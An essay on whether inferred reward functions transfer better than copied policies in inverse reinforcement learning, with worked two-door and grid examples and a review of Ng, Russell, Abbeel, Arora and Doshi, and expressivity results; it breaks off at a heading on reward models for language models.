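# The argument that reward functions are the most transferable description of a task

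## Rewards, policies and the dynamics of an environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to each step. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner watches an agent that already behaves well, the demonstrator, and infers a reward function that would account for its behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known case in which the demonstrator was an expert helicopter operator. The learner inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and a remotely controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres through reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

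The learner could have copied the operator's control movements without inferring a reward. One reason to infer the reward is the claim that it is the best description of the task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This could mean that the demonstrator's true reward still describes the task when the environment changes, or that the reward a learner has inferred from watching still does. The second claim is stronger because it also requires the inference to succeed.

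### The Markov decision process

Most work on the question models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations an agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- the dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (some papers write $T$ and speak of a transition law or kernel);
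- a reward function $R$, which scores each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay.

In Markov dynamics, the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The agent aims to maximize the expected discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero.

In a very small MDP, an agent starts in a state with two doors. Door a leads to room G and door b leads to room H. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in H and the start state, and the episode ends after either room. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that takes door a receives 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, which is discounted to 0.9, so the episode is worth 0.9. An episode through door b is worth 0.

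Authors write the reward function in three ways, according to what the score depends on. $R(s)$ scores the state alone, as in the door example, where $R(G)=1$ and $R(H)=0$. $R(s,a)$ scores the action as well, which suits a task in which some actions cost fuel or effort. $R(s,a,s')$ scores the whole transition, including the state in which the agent ends up. The last form looks the most expressive, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that for a fixed MDP it adds no generality, since one can always average over the possible next states:

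$$R(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

The words "for a fixed MDP" matter here because the sum includes the dynamics $P$, so the averaged reward depends on the environment.

### Policies, values and planning

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action, in every state. In the door example, "take a" is a complete policy because the start state is the only one with a choice.

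Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy reaches the highest possible value in every state, and its values satisfy a pair of equations:

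$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The second uses the value of the best available action. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by choosing an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) defines planning as any computational process that takes a model of the environment, including its dynamics and reward, and produces or improves a policy. The two-door problem is short enough to plan backwards from the end. The rooms have values $V^*(G)=1$ and $V^*(H)=0$. One step earlier, $Q^*(\text{start},a)=0+0.9\times 1=0.9$ and $Q^*(\text{start},b)=0+0.9\times 0=0$, so the optimal policy takes door a. For larger problems, a standard method called value iteration starts from a guess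 at $V^*$ and applies the two equations repeatedly until the values stop changing. When nobody can write down the dynamics, reinforcement learning estimates a good policy from sampled steps.

A reward function determines which action to take only when combined with the environment's dynamics, which the agent either gets from a model or encounters through experience.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

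Behavioural cloning is the direct way to learn from a demonstrator. The learner collects pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, much as one would train a classifier on labelled images. As *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) sets it out, the fitted policy is the one that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability:

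$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. With a handful of states the solution is a table of frequencies: for each state, the share of visits on which the demonstrator took each action. The formula contains no reward and no dynamics. A hundred recordings of someone walking through door a produce the policy "take a", and they would produce the same policy if door a led somewhere else.

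In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, IRL takes as input an MDP without its reward function, together with either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It returns the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour, which usually means one under which that behaviour is optimal or close to it.

Cao and colleagues split IRL into two steps. The first is to estimate the demonstrator's policy from the recorded actions, which can be done by counting how often each action is taken in each state, if every state comes up often enough. The second is the inverse problem itself, recovering a reward from the policy. So in a small MDP the first step is behavioural cloning, and only the second uses the dynamics. One can estimate the dynamics from the same record by counting where each action led, as long as every action also recurs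 in every state.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dynamics and a reward function | A policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Sampled steps, each with its reward | A policy |
| Behavioural cloning | The demonstrator's states and actions | A policy |
| IRL | The demonstrator's states and actions, and usually the dynamics | A reward function |

After inferring a reward through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner must still plan with that reward before it can act. If the dynamics have changed, it can use the new ones when it plans.

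### A demonstrator who sometimes takes the wrong door

An optimal demonstrator never takes door b. If the recordings contain one person who did, then the assumption of perfect optimality gives those recordings a probability of zero, and under the reward in the example no explanation is left. Since people make such slips all the time, much of the IRL literature works with a softer model, the entropy-regularised demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Brian Ziebart and describe a demonstrator that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The quantity to maximise becomes

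$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}_\pi(s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}_\pi(s)$ is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the bonus counts. The best policy for this objective has a closed form, the softmax:

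$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

Here $Q_\lambda$ is the action value including future bonuses. Value iteration computes it as before, except that a smooth function, $V_\lambda(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda)$, replaces the maximum over actions. The policy gives every action a positive probability, with higher probability for actions with higher $Q_\lambda$.

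In the door example the rooms offer no choice, so they add no bonus, and the action values at the start stay at 0.9 and 0. With $\lambda=1$ the demonstrator takes door a about 71% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$ that rises to 99.99%, and with $\lambda=10$ it falls to 52%. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the model approaches the ordinary optimal agent.

Randomness of this kind helps an observer, oddly enough. Suppose room G paid 0.01 instead of 1. An optimal demonstrator would go on taking door a every time, and the recordings would look exactly as they did before. The demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ would drop from 71% to just over 50%. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point: a demonstrator who always picks the best action reveals only which action that is, whereas the probabilities of a regularised one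 also carry information about how far the others fall short. In the door example, rearranging the softmax gives the gap exactly,

$$Q_\lambda(\text{start},a)-Q_\lambda(\text{start},b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{start})}{\pi(b\mid\text{start})},$$

which comes to 0.9 for the 71–29 split. This works only for an observer who already has $\lambda$. Doubling both $\lambda$ and the reward leaves every probability as it was. It also takes for granted that human error has the softmax shape, which is a convenient assumption and a substantial one.

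### Swapping the doors

Now let someone swap the doors, so that a leads to H and b leads to G. The states, the actions, the reward function and the discount factor are all as they were, and only the dynamics have changed. The cloned policy "take a" sends the agent into room H, where it earns 0. The reward function needs no editing, since being in G still pays 1. Planning with it under the new dynamics gives $Q^*(\text{start},a)=0$ and $Q^*(\text{start},b)=0.9$, so the agent takes door b and earns 0.9. (A clone of the $\lambda=1$ demonstrator would average 0.26 after the swap, down from 0.64, and it owes even that to the demonstrator's slips.)

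The argument rests on the intuition that a policy depends on both what the agent wants and how the environment works, so a change in the environment can make the policy fail even if the agent's goal stays the same. Economists make a similar point in the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite as a motivation for IRL. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model built from the old rules predicts badly in the new circumstances. Better predictions require knowing the specific rewards that people face.

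A copied policy can still work after the environment changes, though. It fails when the change is large enough to alter which action is best, and in some problems that takes a large change. If the two doors are put back as they were, but each leads to the wrong room with probability $\varepsilon$, door a is worth $0.9(1-\varepsilon)$ and door b is worth $0.9\,\varepsilon$, so "take a" stays optimal until $\varepsilon$ passes one half. At a noise level of 10%, the copied policy earns 0.81 on average, and no other policy could earn more. This example does not support Arora and Doshi's claim that even slight changes in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, will likely make a learned policy unusable.

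The planner needs the new dynamics to replan. An agent with the true reward but an out-of-date map of the doors will also choose a and end up in room H with nothing. Someone has to tell it about the swap, or it has to find out by walking through the doors.

Whether a reward function transfers also depends on its form. Before the swap, one could have described the task with a reward $R(s,a)$ that gives 0.9 for taking door a at the start, 0 for taking door b, and 0 afterwards. The averaging formula produces this reward from one that gives 0.9 for any step that ends in G. Under the old dynamics, it leads to the same action values at the start as a reward of 1 for being in G. After the swap, it still rewards taking door a, so an agent that plans with it walks into H, as the clone does. Describing a task with a reward function therefore doesn't guarantee that the description will transfer. In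 this example, the reward has to depend on which room the agent reaches.

In the example, the planner is also given the true reward. A learner that has only watched the demonstrator has seen them walk through door a, which is consistent with a reward for being in room G but also with many other rewards.

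## The original claim and the reasons given for it

The claim that the reward function is the most transferable definition of a task took shape over six years. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in three pages for a conference on learning theory. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) worked the problem out for Markov decision processes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) built on that work with a method for learning a skill from a demonstrator.

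### How the wording changed

Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the claim that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. By 2000, Ng and Russell were making a stronger claim. In a sentence quoted by The Gradient, they call the reward function, rather than the policy, the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. Abbeel and Ng added the value function to the comparison, writing "rather than the policy or the value function".

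The addition makes sense because a table of action values goes out of date for the same reason that a policy does. In the two-door example, door a had an action value of 0.9 only while it led to room G. The reward $R(s,a)$ that gave 0.9 for taking door a, and that led the agent into room H after the swap, was this same table relabelled as a reward. So the claim can only be about rewards that score what the demonstrator wants, not every function that can serve as the reward in an MDP.

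Abbeel and Ng do not argue for the claim. They call it the "presupposition" on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests, and conclude only that it "seems natural" to learn the reward function. Their nearest thing to evidence is a footnote about limb movement, which says researchers had found that simple hand-built reward functions often explain complicated behaviour. That finding concerns how succinct reward functions are, not how well they transfer. None of their experiments tests a learned reward in an environment with different dynamics. The abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lists results on other matters: which reward functions make a given policy optimal, three algorithms for choosing among them, and trials on simple problems.

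Designers write reward functions and leave the policy to an algorithm, which they would be unlikely to do if policies were easier to write. This shows that a reward function is a convenient way to specify a task in one environment, but it is only weak evidence that the specification transfers to another.

### Explaining animals and teaching machines

Ng and Russell had two uses for IRL in mind. One was to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising. A biologist who models a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner has to decide what counts as reward for the bee. Nectar is the obvious candidate, but a longer flight to a better flower takes more time and energy and exposes the bee to predators. The biologist can list these factors but has only the bee's behaviour from which to infer how it weighs them.

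Russell cites a study of bee foraging and two studies of how horses change gait. The horse studies show why the choice of reward matters. In 1981 Hoyt and Taylor reported that horses prefer speeds that use little energy for the distance covered. Ten years later Farley and Taylor found that horses on a treadmill switched from a trot to a gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy but reduced the peak forces on their legs. Horses that carried extra weight switched at a lower speed, but at about the same force. A reward that penalises peak force therefore roughly predicts when a loaded horse will switch, while a policy copied from unloaded horses, as a table of gaits by speed, would predict too high a speed.

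Later researchers extended this use to people. Arora and Doshi list work on inferring a person's goal from their actions, predicting taxi routes and anticipating pedestrians' movements.

The other use was to teach a machine a skill whose reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function has to put a number on each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could choose the numbers with any confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want. It is easier to show a learner how to drive. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*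 (2023) notes that it is still hard to write a reward that an agent could never maximise in some unintended way, and gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always be polite.

This second motive is a reason to learn a reward, but it doesn't require the reward to transfer. Abbeel and Ng object that a car cannot follow a recorded trajectory because the traffic is different each time, but in an MDP the positions of the other cars are part of the state. New traffic therefore puts the learner in an unfamiliar state of the same environment, and a policy that reacts to the other cars could in principle cope with it.

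### Precedents in control theory and economics

Control engineers had already asked a similar question. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether a given feedback controller minimises any cost function, which is a reward function with its sign reversed. He solved the problem for linear systems with a single control input.

The simplest such system has one number for its state. Let $x$ be a device's distance from its target and $u$ the control, with $\dot x = x + bu$, so that the distance grows by itself unless the control pushes back, and $b$ measures how strongly the control acts. The controller sets $u=-kx$. The cost is $\int (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$, where $q$ is the weight on being off target relative to the weight on effort. Solving for the best controller, and then turning the solution around, gives

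$$k=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+b^2q}}{b},\qquad q=k^2-\frac{2k}{b}.$$

An observer who sees $k=3$ and knows that $b=1$ can therefore infer $q=3$. Some controllers cannot be explained this way. A gain of $k=1.5$ also keeps the device steady, but the formula gives $q=-0.75$, which would reward missing the target.

The recovered $q$ is useful when the device changes. If a stronger motor doubles $b$, the best gain for $q=3$ falls to about 2.3, and a learner that keeps the copied gain of 3 does only 4% worse than the optimum. If the motor weakens to $b=0.3$, the copied gain can no longer hold the device, which drifts away without limit. Replanning with $q=3$ gives a gain of about 7.1, which holds it.

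Economists made a principle of this second step, reusing a recovered objective under new conditions. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, applies it to changes in government policy. Suppose that all past tax cuts were temporary and that households saved most of the money. A statistical model fitted to those years predicts that households will save most of a permanent cut too. But households with the same preferences would spend more of a permanent cut, because they can count on the money in later years.

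The remedy is structural estimation. The economist writes down the decision problem that people face, leaves a few numbers in their payoffs unknown, and looks for the values under which the best decisions match the recorded ones. Russell cites two economists who worked in this way. Thomas Sargent, in 1978, estimated firms' demand for labour on the assumption that they forecast wages and that changing the size of the workforce is costly. John Rust asked in a 1994 paper whether people behave as the theory of MDPs says they should. His best-known study is about Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. Rust estimated how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the cost of running an old one, and from that computed how many engines Zurcher would order at other prices. A table of past replacements by mileage could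 not have answered the question. (The price of an engine enters the payoff rather than the dynamics, so this is a cousin of the transfer claim and not quite an instance of it.)

These precedents make the claim plausible, but they rely on assumptions that IRL was meant to relax. Rust chose the form of the payoffs and the discount factor and estimated only a handful of numbers from the data. Later identification results in economics showed how much such choices affect the answer. Another assumption is that preferences stay fixed while circumstances change, which is reasonable when the price of bus engines changes, but less so for a household whose tastes shift as it gets used to a higher income.

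### A guarantee without the true reward

Abbeel and Ng prove that their learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but they say it may never recover the demonstrator's reward function. Both can be true because they measure success in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. In the driving task a feature might record whether the car has just hit another one, or whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For any policy $\pi$, one can add up how much of each feature the agent can expect to meet, discounted as usual:

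$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Abbeel and Ng call this list of $k$ numbers the policy's feature expectations. The value of the policy is then $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

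The inequality holds for every permitted set of weights, so the learner does not need to know the demonstrator's weights. The demonstrator also does not need to be optimal, because the result guarantees only that the learner matches the demonstrator's performance.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. It finds weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest possible margin, plans with those weights as the reward, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It repeats this until the margin is at most $\epsilon$. Then either the designer picks a good policy from the collection, or the learner picks one at random for each episode, with probabilities that bring the average close to $\mu_E$.

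The number of demonstrations that suffices, for a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, is

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

which depends on the number of features and does not mention the number of states. It is a cautious figure. For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, it comes to about 100,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tried 64 features on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction, and their learner approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action square by square, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison supports the idea that a reward can be quicker to learn than a policy, although the IRL learner also had the right features and the exact dynamics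 to plan with, and the copying learner used neither.

The algorithm can be run by hand on the two-door example. The features are "in room G" and "in room H", with true weights of 1 and 0. The demonstrator takes door a, so $\mu_E=(0.9,\,0)$. If the algorithm starts from the policy "take b", with feature expectations $(0,\,0.9)$, the weights with the widest margin are about 0.71 for G and −0.71 for H. Planning with these weights gives "take a", which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The learner now earns 0.9 per episode under the true reward, but its learned reward penalizes room H, which the true reward does not.

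That reward still works if the doors are swapped, since G still scores higher than H. But suppose that door a jams, so that an agent who tries it stays where it is and earns nothing, while door b now leads to G 40% of the time and to H otherwise. Under the true reward, door b is worth 0.36 and the jammed door 0, so the agent should take b. Under the learned reward, door b is worth about −0.13, so the agent keeps trying the jammed door. The proof is still sound, because it compares two policies in one environment. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics, so a match under the old dynamics does not guarantee a match under new ones.

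Something similar may have happened in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policy reproduced each one, judged by eye. One style was to drive off the road on the right and come back only to hit cars in the right lane. The demonstrator spent about 71% of the time off the road on the right, and the learned driver spent 73%. Yet the weights behind the learned driver are slightly higher for the right lane (0.0590) than for being off the road on the right (0.0564). On an empty highway, a planner with these weights would stay in the right lane, provided that the features for distance to other cars score every lane alike there. Abbeel and Ng do not print the weights for those features. They noted that the weights generally made intuitive sense, and that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

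### Arora and Doshi's fuller statement

The transfer claim needs a stronger argument than this guarantee, and Arora and Doshi give the fullest version of the usual argument for it. They claim that a slight change in noise spoils a learned policy, which was too strong in the example of the two doors. Their reason is that one cannot straightforwardly revise a policy, whereas the reward function remains as transferable as it was before the change.

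The argument also covers learners whose situation differs from the demonstrator's. A learner with the same environment and goals can use the learned reward as it is. A learner whose environment has additional states probably only has to extend the reward to them, but it would have to discard a learned policy if the new states matter.

This argument moves too quickly in two places. First, Arora and Doshi go from the reward function that represents an agent's preferences to "the learned reward function", as if the two had the same properties. They explain later in the survey that many rewards fit the same observations, including one that is zero everywhere. Second, a reward is easy to extend to new states only when familiar features describe them. The weight on collisions would carry over to a highway with an extra lane, but two minutes of driving on the old highway give no evidence of how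 much the driver would like the new lane.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A reward function is a shorter description of a task than a policy.
2. When the dynamics change, the demonstrator's true reward function still states the task correctly.
3. The demonstrator's behaviour reveals that reward function, at least closely enough to plan with.
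4. The demonstrator is near-optimal, or falls short of optimality in a way that the learner knows.
5. The learner knows the new dynamics or can find them out, and can compute a good policy for them.

Therefore a learner that has to act in a changed environment should infer the demonstrator's reward and replan, instead of copying the demonstrator's actions.

Premises 2 and 5 are enough to support the claim that the true reward transfers, as when an engineer writes the right reward by hand. The claim that an inferred reward transfers also needs premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 depends on premise 4 because a learner can infer preferences from behaviour only with a correct model of how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions.

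The transfer claim does not depend on premise 1. A shorter description may take fewer demonstrations to learn, but a short reward can be wrong in a new environment and a long one can be right. The premises also don't establish how much the learner gains by replanning. For the device with one control, the learner gained 4% by replanning when the motor became stronger, and everything when it became too weak.

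## Whether a reward function is shorter than a policy

Ng and Russell put "succinct" first among the advantages of a reward function, and the word can mean several things. Compared with a policy, a reward function might take fewer bits to write down, need a smaller circuit or neural network to compute, or take fewer examples to learn. A description can be succinct in one of these ways but not another. For example, some rules that fit on one line are too complicated for a small network to compute.

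### Counting bits on a grid

Suppose an agent on a 100 by 100 grid can move north, south, east or west, and has to reach one particular square as quickly as it can. A policy written as a table lists one move for each of the 10,000 squares. A choice among four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits. The reward function is 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere. Given that format, specifying the reward function only requires the goal's position, which takes $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13$ bits. By this count, the reward function is about 1,500 times shorter than the policy.

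The policy can also be written as a rule instead of a table. On an open grid, one optimal policy is to walk east or west to the goal's column, then north or south to its row. Describing this policy takes the same 13 bits for the goal, plus one sentence of instructions.

A fairer measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that outputs $x$. One way to output a policy is to run a planner on the reward function and the dynamics, so

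$$K(\pi)\;\le\;K(R)+K(P)+K(\text{planner})+c,$$

where $c$ is the small cost of joining the parts together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, rely on the same step. They hold the environment fixed, which removes the term for the dynamics, and argue that a policy is then hardly more complex than any pair of planner and reward that produces it.

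Suppose now that walls block one square in five, at random. A table of moves for the 8,000 open squares takes 16,000 bits, and no single sentence can replace it. But a map of the walls takes about 7,200 bits, and together with the 13-bit goal and a few lines of planning code, it determines an optimal policy. The reward is much shorter because it leaves out the map and the planner, both of which the agent needs to reach the goal.

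In this example, leaving out the map makes the reward short and also lets it keep working when someone moves the walls, so neither property causes the other. Using rewards saves bits overall when an agent has many tasks in one environment. A hundred goals on the walled grid take 1.6 million bits as policy tables, or about 1,300 bits as rewards plus the bits for one shared map and planner.

A reward can also be longer than a policy. If the squares were plots of land whose grain yields varied without a pattern, the reward would take 80,000 bits at 8 bits a square, while a table of moves would still take 20,000. If someone put a fence across the land, this long reward would remain as correct as the short one.

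### A reward that encodes a policy

Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the usual view that a reward is a much more succinct description of a task than a policy, but they also define a reward for which this is false. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state, and let

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 for the action that a deterministic policy would choose and 0 for any other action. A program can compute this reward from the policy with one comparison, and it can recover the policy from the reward by choosing the action with reward 1 in each state. The two descriptions therefore have the same length, give or take a few instructions.

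An agent that maximises $R_\pi$ follows $\pi$ whatever the dynamics are. The reward is at most 1 per step, so no policy is worth more than $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. The policy $\pi$ earns exactly this from every state, wherever its actions lead. An agent that deviates from $\pi$ at step $t$ loses $\gamma^t$ and cannot make it up later. If the walls move and the agent replans with $R_\pi$, it computes the same policy $\pi$ and walks into them.

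This reward transfers only the copied behaviour to the new environment. The reward for taking door a was of this kind, and it failed once the doors were swapped. Anyone can rewrite any policy as a reward in this way, so a description is not transferable just because it is a reward function.

One could reply that a learner should prefer short rewards, which would rule out a table of 20,000 bits. The trouble is that some policies are short. Suppose that the goal lies at the eastern end of a corridor and that the recordings show someone who always walks east. A reward of 1 for choosing east takes 2 bits, enough to pick one of the four directions, and a reward of 1 for being on the goal square takes 13. Both account for the recordings. If someone then blocks the corridor and opens a way round, an agent with the 2-bit reward pushes against the barrier for ever, while an agent with the 13-bit reward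 takes the detour. (Armstrong and Mindermann put $R_\pi$ to a wider use, in an argument that a preference for simplicity cannot separate a person's goals from their irrationality.)

### Simple rewards with complicated policies

The length of a program in bits does not measure how much computation it needs. A short program may run for years, but a neural network has to produce an action after a fixed number of layers. Several researchers have therefore asked how large a network or circuit must be to represent each part of a decision problem.

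Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an MDP in which the difference is exponential. The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

$$f(s,0)=2s \bmod 1,\qquad f(s,1)=2s+2^{-H} \bmod 1.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards negligible. The reward is 1 if $s$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise. Taking action 1 subtracts a small penalty (about 0.08 when $\gamma=0.9$). For each action, the graph of the dynamics has at most three straight pieces and the graph of the reward has two.

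When $s$ is written in binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left. The reward depends on the first digit, so the best policy brings as many 1s as possible to the front. Action 1 can turn a 0 further to the right into a 1, which raises the reward about $H$ steps later, when that digit reaches the front. The agent should therefore take action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ of $s$ is 0. This digit switches repeatedly as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, so the graph of the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 2,048 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about $2.5\times10^{30}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

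Settling for an approximation does not help much. Dong and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear policy with 92% of the optimal reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$, so the width of any network with a fixed number of layers must grow exponentially too. Yet the optimal policy takes few bits to describe, because it fits on one line: "take action 1 if digit $H+1$ is 0".

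A planner can supply the missing complexity. If an agent uses the dynamics to look $k$ steps ahead before consulting a learned table or network of action values, the resulting policy can have about $2^k$ times as many pieces. This is a good reason to plan, but it is not quite evidence about rewards, because Dong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward, and they chose a simple one. They compare the dynamics with policies and values. They also often found complicated action values under randomly generated dynamics, so their constructed example is not a rare exception. They note that the dynamics can be the complicated part when some features of the state evolve in an intricate way but don't affect the reward.

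Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar gap from Boolean satisfiability, a famous hard problem. Each state contains a logical formula made of short clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and an assignment of true or false to the variables. At the first step, the agent either gives up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or goes on to set the variables one at a time. If it goes on, the agent receives 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise.

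Computing the reward only requires checking the clauses, which a circuit of fixed depth can do with a number of gates that grows as a power of the formula's length. Choosing the best first action requires knowing whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. This is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method for it, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Feng and Zhong show that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the reward and the dynamics but, if a widely believed conjecture holds, cannot represent the optimal policy.

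That is probably the clearest case in favour of Ng and Russell, because the reward only has to check an answer, while the policy has to find one. But Feng and Zhong also construct a family of MDPs in which the agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit one by one and earns 1 when the output gate has the value 1. In these MDPs, circuits of the same simple class can represent the reward, the dynamics and the optimal policy, and only the optimal values are hard to represent.

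Feng and Zhong propose a general ranking in which the model of the environment is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the values. They concede that the ranking fails for some MDPs, such as one with complicated dynamics and a reward of zero everywhere. Their "model" combines the reward with the dynamics, so the reward is still the simplest part of this MDP. But it is easy to construct an MDP in which the reward is more complex than an optimal policy. Suppose each state contains a 3-SAT formula that the agent cannot change, and the agent receives 1 at each step if the formula has a solution, whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including "always choose action 0", but computing the reward requires solving 3-SAT.

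Theory thus allows either the reward function or the policy to be shorter, and which is typically shorter is an empirical question. Feng and Zhong studied four simulated control tasks, including a running two-legged "half cheetah" and a humanoid. They trained an agent on each task, recorded up to 300,000 steps, and fitted networks of several sizes to the dynamics, the reward, the agent's policy and its action values. In every configuration, the networks fitted the reward more accurately than the policy, relative to how much each varies.

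These results support the claim for the tasks measured. However, engineers wrote those rewards by hand, and rewards that people can write by hand are likely to be simple. The case for inferring a reward is strongest for tasks where nobody can write one down, such as Abbeel and Ng's driving task, and the measurements provide little evidence about those tasks.

### Fewer examples, and where the saving comes from

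The classical argument that a reward takes fewer examples to learn than a policy rests on counting candidates. Other things being equal, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of functions it must choose among. The grid has 10,000 possible goal squares and $4^{10{,}000}$ possible tables of moves, so the logarithms are about 13 bits and 20,000 bits. A single recording of someone who walks to a square and stays there may be enough to identify the goal, whereas a learner that copies moves square by square has to see a move on every square.

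There are few candidate rewards because someone decided beforehand that the reward marks exactly one square. If the learner allows any 8-bit value on each square, it has $256^{10{,}000}$ rewards to consider, and specifying one takes 80,000 bits, which is more than specifying a policy takes.

In larger problems, hand-chosen features also keep the reward function short. Abbeel and Ng's learner had to find only 64 weights on a grid of 16,384 squares because they had already chosen 64 features, and Rust's study of bus engines relied on a similar choice. Someone who knows which features matter has already described much of the task, but the comparison doesn't count that description as part of the reward function's length. A policy built on the same features would also be short, though not necessarily good.

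A different argument concerns demonstrators who solve the same task in different ways. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several actions and takes the one that a learned reward function scores highest. It justifies this design with a result about $n$ demonstrations of a task with $H$ steps. Copying varied demonstrators leaves a shortfall of at least order $\sqrt{1/n}$, whereas the error of a fitted reward function shrinks like $H/n$. Four times as much data would halve the first figure and quarter the second. But the faster rate assumes that the data include the rewards the demonstrators received, which the learner never sees in IRL.

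### Reward models for language models

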